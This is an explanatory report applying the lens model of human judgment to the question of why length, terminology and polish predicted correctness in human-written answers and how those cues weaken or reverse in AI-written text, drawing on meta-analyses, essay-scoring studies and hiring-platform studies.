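# When polish stops indicating correctness: how cues learned from human answers fail in AI-written text

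## What is the lens model, and what does it mean for a cue to be valid?

The lens model is a method from the psychology of judgment for studying how people estimate something they cannot observe directly. The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed it in the mid-twentieth century, and researchers have since used it to study pathologists predicting how long patients will live, bank officers predicting bankruptcies, and meteorologists predicting hail. In each task, the judge uses a set of features, called cues, to estimate a fact that will become known only later or at some expense. A lens model study measures how strongly each cue correlates with the fact and how strongly it correlates with the judge's verdict.

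Experts who grade long written answers face a task of this kind. Suppose a hospital pharmacist has to score forty two-page answers about drug interactions, some written by colleagues and some by a language model (a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text). Fully verifying one answer could take most of a morning, because the pharmacist would have to look up every dose and every claimed interaction. So the pharmacist checks a few claims and judges the rest by whether the answer is long, uses the right terms, and moves in order from mechanism to dose to warning. This is reasonable as long as answers with those features are more likely to be correct.

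Such scores depend partly on the reader. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study in which evaluators judged AI-written answers to executive decision tasks, evaluators' rubric scores correlated with one another at only .29, while their counts of how many checklist items an answer fulfilled correlated at .52. Graders using a checklist look for something specific in the text, whereas a rubric score leaves more room for general impression. But graders can also agree because they share a mistaken habit, so checking their accuracy requires comparing their scores with the truth.

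### The criterion, the score and the cues between them

The lens model describes how a judge uses cues to estimate a criterion, which is the thing being judged. For graded answers, the criterion is whether the answer is correct. The grader never sees this directly, so any accuracy in the scores has to come from the cues. The model is usually drawn with the criterion on the left, the cues in a column in the middle, and the judge's score on the right. Lines spread from the criterion to the cues and meet again at the score, roughly as light does through a convex lens.

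Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, illustrate the lens model with a study by Einhorn. Three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 patients' biopsy slides. The cues were nine characteristics of the slides, and the criterion was the number of months each patient went on to live. The correlation between judgment and survival was almost exactly zero. In the same collection of studies, four weather forecasters, two of them students, reached a correlation of .96 when they predicted temperatures up to a day ahead, so we can infer little about accuracy from expertise without knowing the task.

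The criterion must also be independent of the judges. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled five decades of lens model studies, excluding those that had no criterion data or that used other people's judgments as the criterion. Graders of long answers have good reason to be equally strict. If the answer key is the verdict of a second panel that also likes long answers, length will look like a sign of correctness even if it only reflects the panels' shared preference. A usable key might come from a calculation with a known result, code that passes its tests, or a slow line-by-line check by people who take no part in the scoring.

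Once there is a criterion, a cue's validity and its utilization can be measured separately. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is related to the criterion in a given set of answers, and cue utilization is how strongly it is related to the grader's scores. The two are calculated from different data. For example, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) studies language models that stand in for survey respondents. It measures the validity of each personal attribute from real people's replies and its utilization from the model's replies.

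Much research on AI answers measures only utilization. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 responses from 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Among responses to the same prompt, features such as length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities those people had been asked about in a survey. This is evidence about what raters reward, but the analysis had no independent record of which responses were correct. It therefore leaves open whether rewarding length was a mistake or served the raters well because the long responses were mostly right.

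(Psychologists often write "ecological validity" where this account has "cue validity". According to *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, Brunswik coined the phrase for the correlation between cues and the states and traits of a stimulus, and Martin Orne later adapted it to mean something else, namely whether experimental findings hold outside the laboratory.)

Cues also differ in what they require of the reader. A reader can pick up a surface cue, such as the word count, the number of headings or the density of technical terms, without knowing whether anything in the text is true. A content cue requires checking or understanding what the answer claims, for instance whether a stated dose matches the reference book. Terminology can provide either kind. The number of pharmacological terms is a surface cue, because counting them takes no pharmacology. Whether a term is used correctly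 is a content cue, because a reader needs some pharmacology to notice that the writer has confused an enzyme inhibitor with an enzyme inducer. Content cues are still fallible, since an answer can pass every spot check and be wrong in a sentence that nobody checked.

### Two regressions and one equation

To put numbers on the drawing, the analyst fits two linear regressions. A linear regression finds the weights with which a set of cues best predicts some quantity. In Karelaia and Hogarth's notation, with cues X_1 to X_k, the two are:

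Y_e = β_e1·X_1 + … + β_ek·X_k + ε_e

Y_s = β_s1·X_1 + … + β_sk·X_k + ε_s

Y_e is the criterion, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and Y_s is the grader's score. The β's in the upper line are the weights that best predict correctness. Those in the lower line are the weights that best reproduce the grader. Each ε is a residual, the part of the criterion or of the score that the weighted cues fail to predict. The lens model equation then ties the two regressions together:

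r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Achievement, r_a, is the correlation between the grader's scores and the criterion, and it is what a grading panel ultimately cares about. Predictability, R_e, is the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the cues. It is a property of the answers and doesn't depend on the grader. When C is zero, achievement cannot exceed R_e, because the grader's scores then track the criterion only through the weighted cues.

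Consistency, R_s, is the correlation between the grader's scores and the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces them. The name is slightly misleading because R_s will be low not only for a grader who scores the same answer differently on different days, but also for one who always gives it the same score but relies on a cue the analyst left out.

The matching index, G, is the correlation between correctness as predicted from the cues and the grader's scores as predicted from the same cues. It equals 1 when the grader's weights are proportional to the weights that best predict correctness. It falls as the grader relies on the wrong cues, and it becomes negative when the grader's weighting overall tends to favor answers whose cues predict lower correctness.

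That leaves C, the correlation between the two sets of residuals. According to Karelaia and Hogarth, it may differ from zero because the analyst has omitted a variable or because people use the cues in a nonlinear way. For example, the pharmacist may recognize a classic mistake that none of the listed cues captures, and mark the answer down for it. The score and correctness then fall below what the cues predict in the same cases, which raises C. Or answers of middling length may be the best, and the grader may know it. A straight line through length then misses this pattern in both the scores and correctness.

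The equation is an identity. If the criterion and the scores are each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, their covariance is r_a. Each is the sum of a predicted part and a residual. Regression residuals are uncorrelated with every cue in the regression, so the residual on one side has no covariance with the predicted part on the other. That leaves r_a as the sum of two covariances, one between the predicted parts and one between the residuals. The predicted parts have standard deviations R_e and R_s and correlate at G, so their covariance is G·R_e·R_s. The residuals have standard deviations √(1−R_e²) and √(1−R_s²) and correlate at C, so their covariance is C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²).

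Every term in the equation is a correlation, so the equation does not measure leniency. A grader who gives every answer ten points too many gets the same r_a as a stricter colleague whose scores are each ten points lower. Karelaia and Hogarth add that the method implicitly penalizes errors in both directions equally, which may not suit every field setting. It would not suit questions about drug interactions, where passing a dangerous answer is worse than failing a sound one.

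### A worked example with human answers

The figures below are invented for illustration. They describe a set of answers that people wrote, using three cues: length, the amount of technical terminology, and the share of sampled claims that pass a check. The cues are standardized (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and uncorrelated with one another, so a cue's regression weight equals its correlation. C is zero.

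| Cue | Kind | Validity | Grader's weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Surface | .40 | .50 | .20 |
| Terminology | Surface | .40 | .40 | .16 |
| Share of sampled claims that survive a check | Content | .50 | .40 | .20 |

With uncorrelated cues, the squared correlations add, so R_e = √(.40² + .40² + .50²) = √.57 = .755 and R_s = √(.50² + .40² + .40²) = √.57 = .755. The products in the last column sum to .56, which is the covariance of the two sets of predictions. Dividing by R_e·R_s gives G = .56/.57 = .98, and achievement is r_a = .98 × .755 × .755 = .56.

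This grader gives length too much weight and the checked claims too little, but correcting the weights would barely improve its achievement. With perfectly proportional weights, G would be 1 and r_a would rise from .56 to .57. Inconsistency lowers achievement far more. If the grader applied the same slightly wrong weights with perfect consistency, R_s would be 1 and achievement would be G·R_e, or .74. Karelaia and Hogarth find the same pattern in real data. Replacing judges with a linear model of their own judgments would raise average achievement from .55 to .64, because the model keeps their weights and removes the inconsistency.

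In the last column of the table, length and terminology together contribute .36 of the .56, so almost two thirds of this grader's accuracy comes from surface cues. Relying on these cues is reasonable for this set of answers because they are valid here, but the grader would be much less accurate on a set where they were not.

If a little unlisted knowledge had raised C to .17, the equation's second term would have added .17 × .43, or about .07, and achievement would have been .63.

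Real cues overlap, so a cue's validity can depend on which other cues are considered. Long answers, for example, tend to contain more technical terms. Suppose length correlates with correctness at .30 and terminology at .50, and the two cues correlate with each other at .60. In a regression on both cues, the weight of length is (.30 − .60 × .50)/(1 − .60²) = 0. Length is a valid cue for a grader who looks at nothing else, but it adds nothing once the grader has taken terminology into account. An analyst who reports a cue's validity should therefore say whether the figure is a correlation or a regression weight.

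### How well judges do on average

The invented grader is fairly close to the average in real studies. Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper covers 259 task environments from 78 papers, with close to 320,000 judgments. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers. The table shows their means alongside those of Kaufmann and colleagues, who pooled 31 studies with up to 49 tasks.

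| Source | r_a | G | R_e | R_s | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all 259 environments | .55 | .81 | .79 | .80 | .05 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, 27 environments with experts | .49 | .68 | .74 | .83 | .17 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected for sampling error only | .39 | .63 | .73 | .77 | – |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected for further artifacts | .45 | .77 | .81 | .85 | – |

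In an earlier study, *A meta-analysis of judgment achievement as defined by the lens model equation*, Kaufmann and Athanasou (2009) found a mean achievement of .42 across 43 tasks, ranging from .22 in psychology to .58 in a mixed group of other professions.

Most of the gap between .55 and the lower figures probably comes from the choice of studies. Kaufmann and colleagues excluded any study in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task, reasoning that business managers and physicians seldom find out how their judgments turned out. Karelaia and Hogarth included such studies, and in their data the average is .44 for environments without an opportunity to learn and .60 for those with one. For graders who rarely find out whether an answer they passed was correct, a benchmark in the low .40s looks fairer. The other correction in the table, for artifacts such as unreliable measurement,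 raises every index. It matters here because a right-or-wrong criterion tends to lower correlations.

The row for experts is the closest to grading panels. Experts have a lower G than novices (.68 against .83), but they also worked on less predictable tasks. Once Karelaia and Hogarth control for predictability and for C, expertise has no significant effect on matching or on achievement, and experts are more consistent. Experts also have a higher C than novices (.17 against .03). With the expert averages, the second term of the equation contributes about .06 of an achievement of .49. This contribution is modest, but it suggests that experts often use something valid that the analyst's list of cues leaves out.

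Two other comparisons in the meta-analysis bear on long answers. Average matching is .88 with two or three cues and .71 with more than three, and a two-page answer offers dozens. C is also higher when judges have to find the cues themselves, as a grader reading prose always does, than when the experimenter supplies the cues' values (.13 versus .03). So an analyst who lists only length, headings and terminology should expect to miss part of what a good grader does. The papers in the meta-analysis date from 1954 to 2006, so none concerned text from a modern language model.

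### Validity belongs to a population of answers

The validity of length as a cue is a correlation, so it describes the set of cases it was computed from and can change in another set. Brunswik built his approach to research on this point. Hammond (1998) explains in *Representative Design* that, as Brunswik saw it, researchers may generalize a result only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled.

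A cue's validity can fall simply because the cue varies less. In the worked example, length has a validity of .40 among the human answers. Suppose the next round of the same exam imposes a word limit that halves the spread of lengths, but an extra hundred words still goes with the same gain in correctness. The variance in correctness that length accounts for falls from .16 to .04, while the other .84 is unchanged, so the new correlation is √(.04/.88), or .21. The validity of length has nearly halved, though the people writing the answers know as much as they did before. If every answer had the same length, length could not help a grader judge correctness.

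The grader's weights are habits formed on earlier sets of answers, and they do not adjust automatically when the grader moves to a new set. A panel therefore has to estimate cue validity again for each population it grades, such as first-year students, practicing pharmacists, or a particular language model answering a particular kind of question.

A cue is also always valid for a particular criterion, and in discussions of AI text it is easy to confuse authorship with correctness. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, uses the lens model to study whether language models can tell if a person or an AI wrote a German text. Simple classifiers based on word sequences separated the two groups well, so word choice was a valid cue to authorship. This does not show that it was also a cue to correctness. For the newspaper texts in that study, a language model wrote a counterpart to each journalist's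 article at the same length, with instructions built around the same names, places, dates and numbers. Style could therefore reveal which article the AI wrote without indicating which was more accurate.

Knowing who wrote an answer helps predict whether it is correct only if people and machines differ in how often they are right. If the pharmacist's colleagues and the language model each answer 70 percent of the questions correctly, knowing for certain who wrote an answer does not by itself help separate right answers from wrong ones, though the pharmacist could use it to decide which cues to trust.

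## Why did length, vocabulary and organization ever indicate correctness in human work?

Suppose one of the pharmacist's forty answers concerns a patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and now needs the antibiotic clarithromycin. A writer who knows that the two drugs should not be taken together usually also knows why. Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks simvastatin down, so the simvastatin builds up and can damage muscle. The writer will probably explain this, which makes the answer longer and more technical than one from a colleague who is guessing. Naming the enzyme doesn't make the answer correct, but the explanation and the correct answer both come from knowing how the drugs interact.

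This common cause is one reason a surface cue can be valid in human writing. The other is that clear headings and careful phrasing take effort, and a writer willing to spend effort on them may well have spent some on checking the doses too. Polish also takes less effort for able writers.

### How the two explanations work

In the common-cause explanation, the writer's knowledge of the question, K, is the only thing that connects the cue to correctness. If all three variables are standardized, the cue equals a·K plus noise, and correctness equals b·K plus unrelated noise. The cue's validity, meaning its correlation with correctness, is then a·b. For example, if terminology correlates with knowledge at .6 and correctness correlates with knowledge at .7, the validity of terminology is .42. Validity is therefore high only when both links are strong. The cue would be useless among writers who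 know equally much about the question, because it predicts correctness only through differences in knowledge.

For the cost explanation, the best evidence comes from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examined the proposals that freelancers write when they apply for work online. Better proposals predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, even after controls for other information that employers might use. Once the analysis took account of the effort behind each application, however, the proposals no longer significantly predicted the outcome. They had been informative largely because they reflected effort. (This kind of signal weakens when effort becomes unnecessary. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52 percent after a job platform introduced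 an AI writing tool.)

The finding suggests what a bluffer would need to fake each kind of cue, although it is about five-star ratings, not correctness. Anyone willing to put in the time can fake a cue that depends only on effort, but a bluffer has to learn the material, or imitate someone who has, to fake one that depends on knowledge.

### Judging what a stranger knows from a few words

Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, tested how well people can infer knowledge from writing. They recruited 100 people online as informants and gave each four subjects from a list that ranged from chemistry to *The Lord of the Rings*. Each informant picked two subjects they felt they knew well, and the researchers assigned the other two at random. In each subject, the informant answered 30 multiple-choice questions and described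 12 images. The researchers measured knowledge by the share of questions answered correctly, so the measure did not depend on anyone's opinion of the writing.

Raters then counted the specific statements in each description, those that went beyond what anyone could see in the picture. "Stephen King, the writer of Jurassic Park" contains two, a correct name and a false claim about the book, which Michael Crichton wrote. In this report's terms, the number of specific statements is a surface cue and their truth is a content cue.

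Informants who knew more made more specific statements (r = .453). Those who got over 90 percent of the questions right averaged 1.68 specific statements per description, against .55 for those who got less than half right. Word count was a much poorer guide to knowledge, with a correlation of only .103, which Bower and colleagues do not count as evidence of a relationship. Informants wrote slightly more about subjects they had chosen themselves (9.9 words against 8.8), as the common-cause explanation would predict, but this is of little use to a grader comparing answers from different people.

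Next, 160 evaluators read descriptions of the same images by two informants and picked the one they thought had scored higher. With one description from each informant, typically about seven words long, they were right 65 percent of the time. With twelve, they were right 74 percent of the time. The realistic ceiling was 79 percent, because 30 questions measure knowledge imperfectly. Even someone who knew how both informants had done on half of the questions could predict the winner on the other half only 79 percent of the time. One short description from each informant therefore got evaluators about halfway from guessing to the ceiling.

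To find out how they did it, Bower and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions, which correspond to the two sides of the lens model. One predicts which informant knew more, and the other predicts which informant the evaluator chose:

log-odds that A knows more than B = w_0 + .22·(n_A − n_B) − .26·(m_A − m_B)

log-odds that the evaluator picks A = w_0 + .32·(n_A − n_B) − .36·θ·(m_A − m_B)

Here n is the number of specific statements an informant made, m is the number of those that were false, and θ is the share of questions that the evaluator answered correctly. The constant w_0 takes its own value in each regression. A false statement counts toward both n and m, so its net effect is the sum of two terms. The coefficients imply the following changes in log-odds:

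| | One more true statement | One more false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Informant really is more knowledgeable | +.22 | −.04 |
| Chosen by an evaluator who scored 50% | +.32 | +.14 |
| Chosen by an evaluator who scored 75% | +.32 | +.05 |
| Chosen by an evaluator who scored 90% | +.32 | .00 |

An evaluator who knew half of the answers gave a false detail almost half as much credit as a true one. Bower and colleagues describe such evaluators as counting specific statements whether true or false, and more knowledgeable ones as penalizing false specifics. The coefficients suggest that both descriptions are slightly too strong. Even evaluators who knew 90 percent of the answers hardly penalized a false detail, though they gave it no credit. That was close to the right policy, since in these data a false detail was nearly uninformative about who knew more.

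Counting details worked for the less knowledgeable evaluators because only about 14 percent of the specific statements were false. Bower and colleagues name this as a limitation and call for studies with equal numbers of true and false statements. Knowing the subject helped only modestly overall, with a correlation of .226 between evaluators' own scores and their accuracy.

Vocabulary can help readers who lack the knowledge to check what a text says. In *Tell-Tale Words*, Toma and D'Angelo (2015) asked lay readers to judge online medical advice from doctors and from laypeople. Only long words helped the readers tell the two apart. However, the study measured whether readers could tell who had written the advice, not whether the advice was sound. Bower and colleagues cite research in which people found longer advice more useful, and note that some of the cues people rely on do not predict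 whether advice improves performance.

### What one rare fact reveals

A single technical term can be informative about the rest of an answer because of how knowledge is distributed among people. In *Using the Nested Structure of Knowledge to Infer What Others Know*, Dubourg, Dheilly and colleagues (2025) propose that knowledge is nested. People who know little tend to know only common facts, and people who know rare facts mostly know the common ones too. This is partly because of the order in which people learn. Students normally learn calculus before differential geometry, so a correct remark about differential geometry is good evidence that its author can also differentiate.

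Dubourg and colleagues told each of 848 American adults that another person had correctly answered one question from a set of 15 on superheroes, American history or astronomy. The participants estimated how rare that knowledge was and guessed which of the other 14 questions the person had got right. The resulting estimates were within two points of the correct figure 49 percent of the time, against 23 percent by chance. Averaged over many participants, the estimates correlated with actual knowledge at .86.

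Participants who knew almost nothing about a theme did nearly as well. Among the least knowledgeable 30 percent, 46 percent came within two points, although those assigned American history had answered only one question in 15 correctly on average. They could tell that a fact was rare without knowing much else about the theme. This may be how a grader from a neighboring specialty learns something from terminology without being able to check it fully.

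The .86 describes the average of many people's guesses, so a panel should not expect a single grader to match it. Nestedness is also weaker across themes than within them, so a correct remark about enzymes is better evidence that the writer knows pharmacology than that they know statistics. Finally, the inference assumes that people learn common facts before rare ones. Dubourg and colleagues point out that people can now easily pick up a rare fact without the basics, and suggest that future studies look at how people might abuse this.

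### Essay scores are not a record of correctness

Essay scoring has by far the largest literature on length, vocabulary and organization, and it clearly shows that graders give higher scores to longer essays. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, coded 2,820 essays from the SAT, the American college admission test, and found a correlation of .62 between word count and score. The correlation varies widely across other collections of essays. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports .71 for one set of human-scored essays and .37 for another, and *Automatic Text Scoring Using Neural Networks* (2016) found only .30.

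Vocabulary and organization also correlate with human scores. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) summarizes a literature review that found higher-rated essays typically have more sophisticated words, more complex sentences and greater cohesion. For short-answer questions, *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?* (2014) notes that the use of particular words strongly predicts the score. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), counts of transition phrases and conjunctions, a rough proxy for organization, correlated with human scores at .31 to .50.

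Length may account for part of these figures. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) found that the number of argument components in an essay correlates with its score at over .3, but longer essays also contain more of these components. SAT essays with five paragraphs received the highest average score, but Kobrin and colleagues found that the number of paragraphs explained almost no additional variation in scores once they controlled for word count.

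All of these are correlations with a grader's score, so in the lens model they measure utilization. They would measure validity only if the score were the criterion, which it isn't for correctness. In the Los Angeles Times' *New SAT* (2005), Perelman, a critic of the test, quoted the official scorers' guide as allowing factual errors that "do not affect the quality of their essays". The guide's examples included dating the start of the American Revolution to 1842. A former scorer recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *How I Gamed the SAT* that the rules were to read each essay once, quickly, and score it on overall impression.

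Kobrin and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of how much of the link between length and score reflects real skill, because the SAT writing section combined the essay with multiple-choice questions. Word count correlated at .62 with the essay score but at only .42 with the section score, which included the essay. The essay and section scores correlated at .73. Together, these figures imply that among essays with the same score, length had a slightly negative correlation (about −.06) with the section score. So, if anything, the writers of longer essays did a little worse on the multiple-choice questions. Those questions test a narrower skill than essay writing does, but this is roughly what one would expect if scorers gave length a bit more credit than it deserved.

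Fleckenstein and colleagues had better measures of skill. They studied 2,722 German and Swiss students who wrote timed essays in English, and combined school grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' own view of their writing into a single measure of proficiency. Proficiency correlated with length at .36. After controlling for proficiency and other factors, length explained a further 24 percent of the variance in expert scores, which suggests that the experts rewarded length for its own sake or that length reflected a skill the tests had missed. One such skill is fluency, since few students can write a long essay in a foreign language in 30 minutes. Fleckenstein and colleagues expect length to be a poorer guide in classrooms with more generous time limits, and in genres such as e-mail, where readers want brevity.

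Fleckenstein and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 84 trainee teachers rated essays chosen so that length and expert score were unrelated. The trainees tended to mark longer essays down, especially weak ones. Among essays that experts had scored 2, the trainees gave the short ones an average of 2.33 and the long ones 1.49. The trainees may have been biased against length. Alternatively, the experts may have been too generous to long essays, in which case a long essay with a 2 really was worse than a short one with a 2, and the trainees were right to mark it lower. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that novices would be less biased than trained raters, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right without a criterion independent of both groups.

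### When events decide who was right

Forecasts avoid this problem because the outcome doesn't depend on how anyone wrote. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) collected 55,099 predictions with written justifications from 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. It ranked the users by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Scores were standardized within each question so that nobody gained by choosing easy ones.

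The 500 best forecasters wrote justifications averaging 69.1 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), while the 500 worst averaged 47.0. The best also wrote prose that was harder to read, with more nouns and numbers, and quoted outside sources more often. Length and dense vocabulary did go with being right in these forecasts, which were judged against actual events.

But the differences were too small to identify good forecasters reliably. A classifier using only such textual features could tell the 500 best forecasters from the 500 worst with 59.3 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It also had all of a forecaster's justifications, whereas a grader usually sees one answer. Features closer to how people reason did better, at 65.5 percent. One of these was the share of uncertain statements, which was higher for the better forecasters. "It seems unlikely" was typical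 of the best group and "it will be" of the worst, so a reader who took a confident tone as a sign of knowledge would have been misled.

### Fluent bluffers and terse experts

Even a cue that correlates reasonably well with proficiency misleads in many individual cases. In Fleckenstein and colleagues' data, the correlation between essay length and proficiency was .36. If both are normally distributed, the longer of two randomly chosen essays comes from the more proficient student with probability 1/2 + arcsin(.36)/π, or about 62 percent, so a grader who went by length alone would pick the wrong student about 38 percent of the time.

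Some of those errors come from people who write fluently about things they have got wrong. Perelman describes a sample SAT essay that received a perfect 6 even though its writer claimed that two shots were fired at Fort Sumter in late 1862. The attack took place in early 1861 and involved about 4,000 shots. Such precise, invented details would have impressed the less knowledgeable evaluators in Bower and colleagues' experiment.

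Other errors penalize people who know the subject and see no need to write much about it. One SAT essay of 220 words, well below the average of 290, scored 11 out of 12. An experienced pharmacist might answer the simvastatin question with "No, stop the statin until the antibiotic course is finished." That answer is correct and the ward can act on it, but it is only ten words long, has no headings and doesn't mention the enzyme.

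## What happens to those links when a machine writes the text?

A language model can answer the simvastatin question in a few seconds, with headings, the name of the enzyme and a warning about muscle damage, whether it recommends stopping the statin or continuing it. When people wrote the answers themselves, polished ones were more likely to be correct because polish took knowledge or effort. With a language model, people need much less of either to produce it.

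When a machine writes the text, the link between a cue and correctness can fail in three ways. With a restricted range, the answers barely differ on the cue. With decoupling, they still differ on the cue, but the differences no longer depend on knowledge. With reversal, the more polished answers are more often wrong. The table gives an invented example of each, starting from a cue that correlates with correctness at .40. For simplicity, correctness is a continuous score, and both it and the cue start with a standard deviation of 1. The slope is the average change in correctness for each extra unit of the cue.

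| Set of answers | Spread of the cue | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 1.00 | .40 | .40 |
| Restricted range | .30 | .40 | .13 |
| Decoupling | 1.00 | .00 | .00 |
| Reversal | .65 | −.43 | −.43 |

The correlation between a cue and knowledge shrinks both when answers become more alike (restricted range) and when the cue loses some of its connection to knowledge (partial decoupling), so a panel that looks only at correlations can't tell the two apart. The slope distinguishes them because it falls with partial decoupling but stays the same if the answers only become more alike.

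Most of the evidence comes from settings other than grading. The studies of job applications and scientific manuscripts below all involved people who used AI to help them write. They measured hiring, job ratings or publication, not correctness. Only some of the experiments that trained models on human approval checked whether the machine-written answers were correct.

### When every answer is polished

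Halving the spread of a cue, as in the earlier example of a word limit, lowered its correlation with correctness from .40 to .21. A model that writes every answer in the same style could narrow the spread much further. If the spread falls to 30 percent of what it was, the variance in correctness that the cue accounts for falls from .16 to .16 × .30², or .0144. The other .84 is unchanged, so the new correlation is √(.0144/.8544), or .13. In general, if u is the new spread as a fraction of the old one,

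r_new = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) found this kind of narrowing in a field experiment at Tilburg and Utrecht universities in the Netherlands. In spring 2024, 137 students had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies. The researchers randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT, and recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing who had used it. Access to ChatGPT raised the quality of the letters by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. Weaker applicants gained most, so the letters became more alike in quality.

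However, the students with ChatGPT were no more likely to get an interview. Recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity, and neither improved. ChatGPT mainly helped with generic parts such as the introduction and conclusion. It reduced grammatical mistakes by 39 percent but made the text harder to read by using longer words. So a tool can narrow differences in overall polish while leaving a more personal cue, such as motivation, largely unchanged.

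Abbas Nejad and colleagues then asked 401 recruiters to evaluate some of the letters. The recruiters did no better than chance at identifying which applicants had access to ChatGPT. When the researchers told them who had access, average ratings did not change, but recruiters rated the best letters more highly if the applicant had written them without AI. The experiment used random assignment, but it did not follow the applicants into jobs. It shows that the spread narrowed, but the loss of information about the applicants is an inference from that.

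On a real job platform, the spread in proposal scores seems to have grown. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert scored proposals on Freelancer.com from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they engaged with the job post. The standard deviation was 2.96 before ChatGPT's release and 4.63 in the spring and summer of 2024. Cui and colleagues studied the same platform with a simpler measure based on shared keywords. They report a standard deviation of .135 before the platform introduced its AI writing tool and .164 over the whole study period.

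This makes sense because only some applicants used the tool, so their highly tailored proposals arrived alongside generic ones from everyone else. A grading panel might see the same thing, since mixing machine answers with human ones can make a cue vary more overall, even if the machine answers differ little among themselves.

### When polish no longer depends on knowledge

In the common-cause example, terminology had a validity of .42, the product of its correlation with the writer's knowledge (.6) and the correlation between knowledge and correctness (.7). If a tool supplies the right terms regardless of what the writer knows, the first correlation falls to 0, and so does the validity. Correctness can still depend just as strongly on knowledge, but the terms no longer help a reader judge how much the writer knows.

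Suppose the correlation between polish and correctness is .42 in the human-written half of a set of answers and 0 in the machine-written half. If the two halves have the same averages and spreads for both measures, the correlation in the whole set is .21. It will be lower if the machine-written answers are more polished but less often correct, and higher if they are more polished and more often correct.

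When a model writes the whole answer, the relevant knowledge is the model's. Its answers might still be longer or more technical on subjects it handles well, but this needs to be measured. The hiring studies concern the simpler case, in which a person writes with a tool and the text depends less directly on that person's knowledge or effort.

Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on a job post and the submission of a proposal. They regressed the proposal's tailoring score on the log of that time, comparing proposals by the same worker. Before ChatGPT, the slope was .62, so workers wrote more tailored proposals when they spent longer on them. In 2024, the slope was .50 for proposals written without the platform's AI tool and −.35 for those written with it, so the AI-written proposals that took longer were less tailored.

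A likely reason is that the quickest users submitted the tool's draft as it was. Cui and colleagues found that workers edited most AI drafts little or not at all, and the drafts were already closely tailored to the job. But workers who spent one standard deviation longer revising a draft were 0.29 percentage points more likely to receive an offer, a difference equal to about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. If this is because their letters were better, effort still improved letters in ways that a measure of tailoring didn't capture.

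The result in *Making Talk Cheap* most relevant to validity is that higher-scoring proposals stopped predicting whether a hired worker would complete the job successfully. Successful completion happens after the employer has read the proposal and partly reflects the work itself. But it can be observed only for hired workers, and choosing them partly by their proposals can distort the correlation between proposal and outcome.

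Callbacks and job offers are the employer's own decisions, so in the lens model they belong with the grader's scores, and a weaker link between them and the proposal means lower cue utilization. Galdin and Silbert expressed utilization in dollars. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances by as much as bidding $25.67 less. In 2024 the figure was $14.85. The standard deviation had also grown, so the fall per point was steeper. Their estimates imply that each point on the scale was worth about $9 before and about $3 afterwards.

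The 52 percent fall that Cui and colleagues found in the link between tailoring and callbacks is also a change in utilization. To check whether the fall was a side effect of the AI tool moving many letters into a range where extra tailoring had never increased callbacks much, they divided letters into ten bands by how tailored they were. After the tool arrived, each of the other nine bands had a smaller advantage over the least tailored band, so employers were giving less credit than before to equally tailored letters.

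Workers who wrote their own letters lost credit too. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 35.8 percent for letters written without the tool and by 69.8 percent for letters written with it. (Some of the letters written without it may have come from other AI systems, such as GPT-4.) Employers who had hired on the platform before reduced their reliance on tailoring by about half, and those who hadn't by a little over a quarter. Meanwhile, the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22 percent stronger.

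Employers therefore adjusted within months, without being told to. It is less clear whether they adjusted by the right amount, because Cui and colleagues did not relate tailoring to how well the hired workers did the job. Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal altogether by simulating a market without written proposals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

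### How selecting for approval can reverse a cue

Decoupling can at most reduce a correlation to zero, but selection can make it negative, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Suppose polish and correctness are independent and normally distributed, they count equally toward a grader's approval, and readers see only the tenth of answers with the highest approval. An answer weak in one trait can get into that tenth only by being unusually strong in the other, so any wrong answers readers see will be unusually polished. Among the answers they see, the two traits correlate at about −.71.

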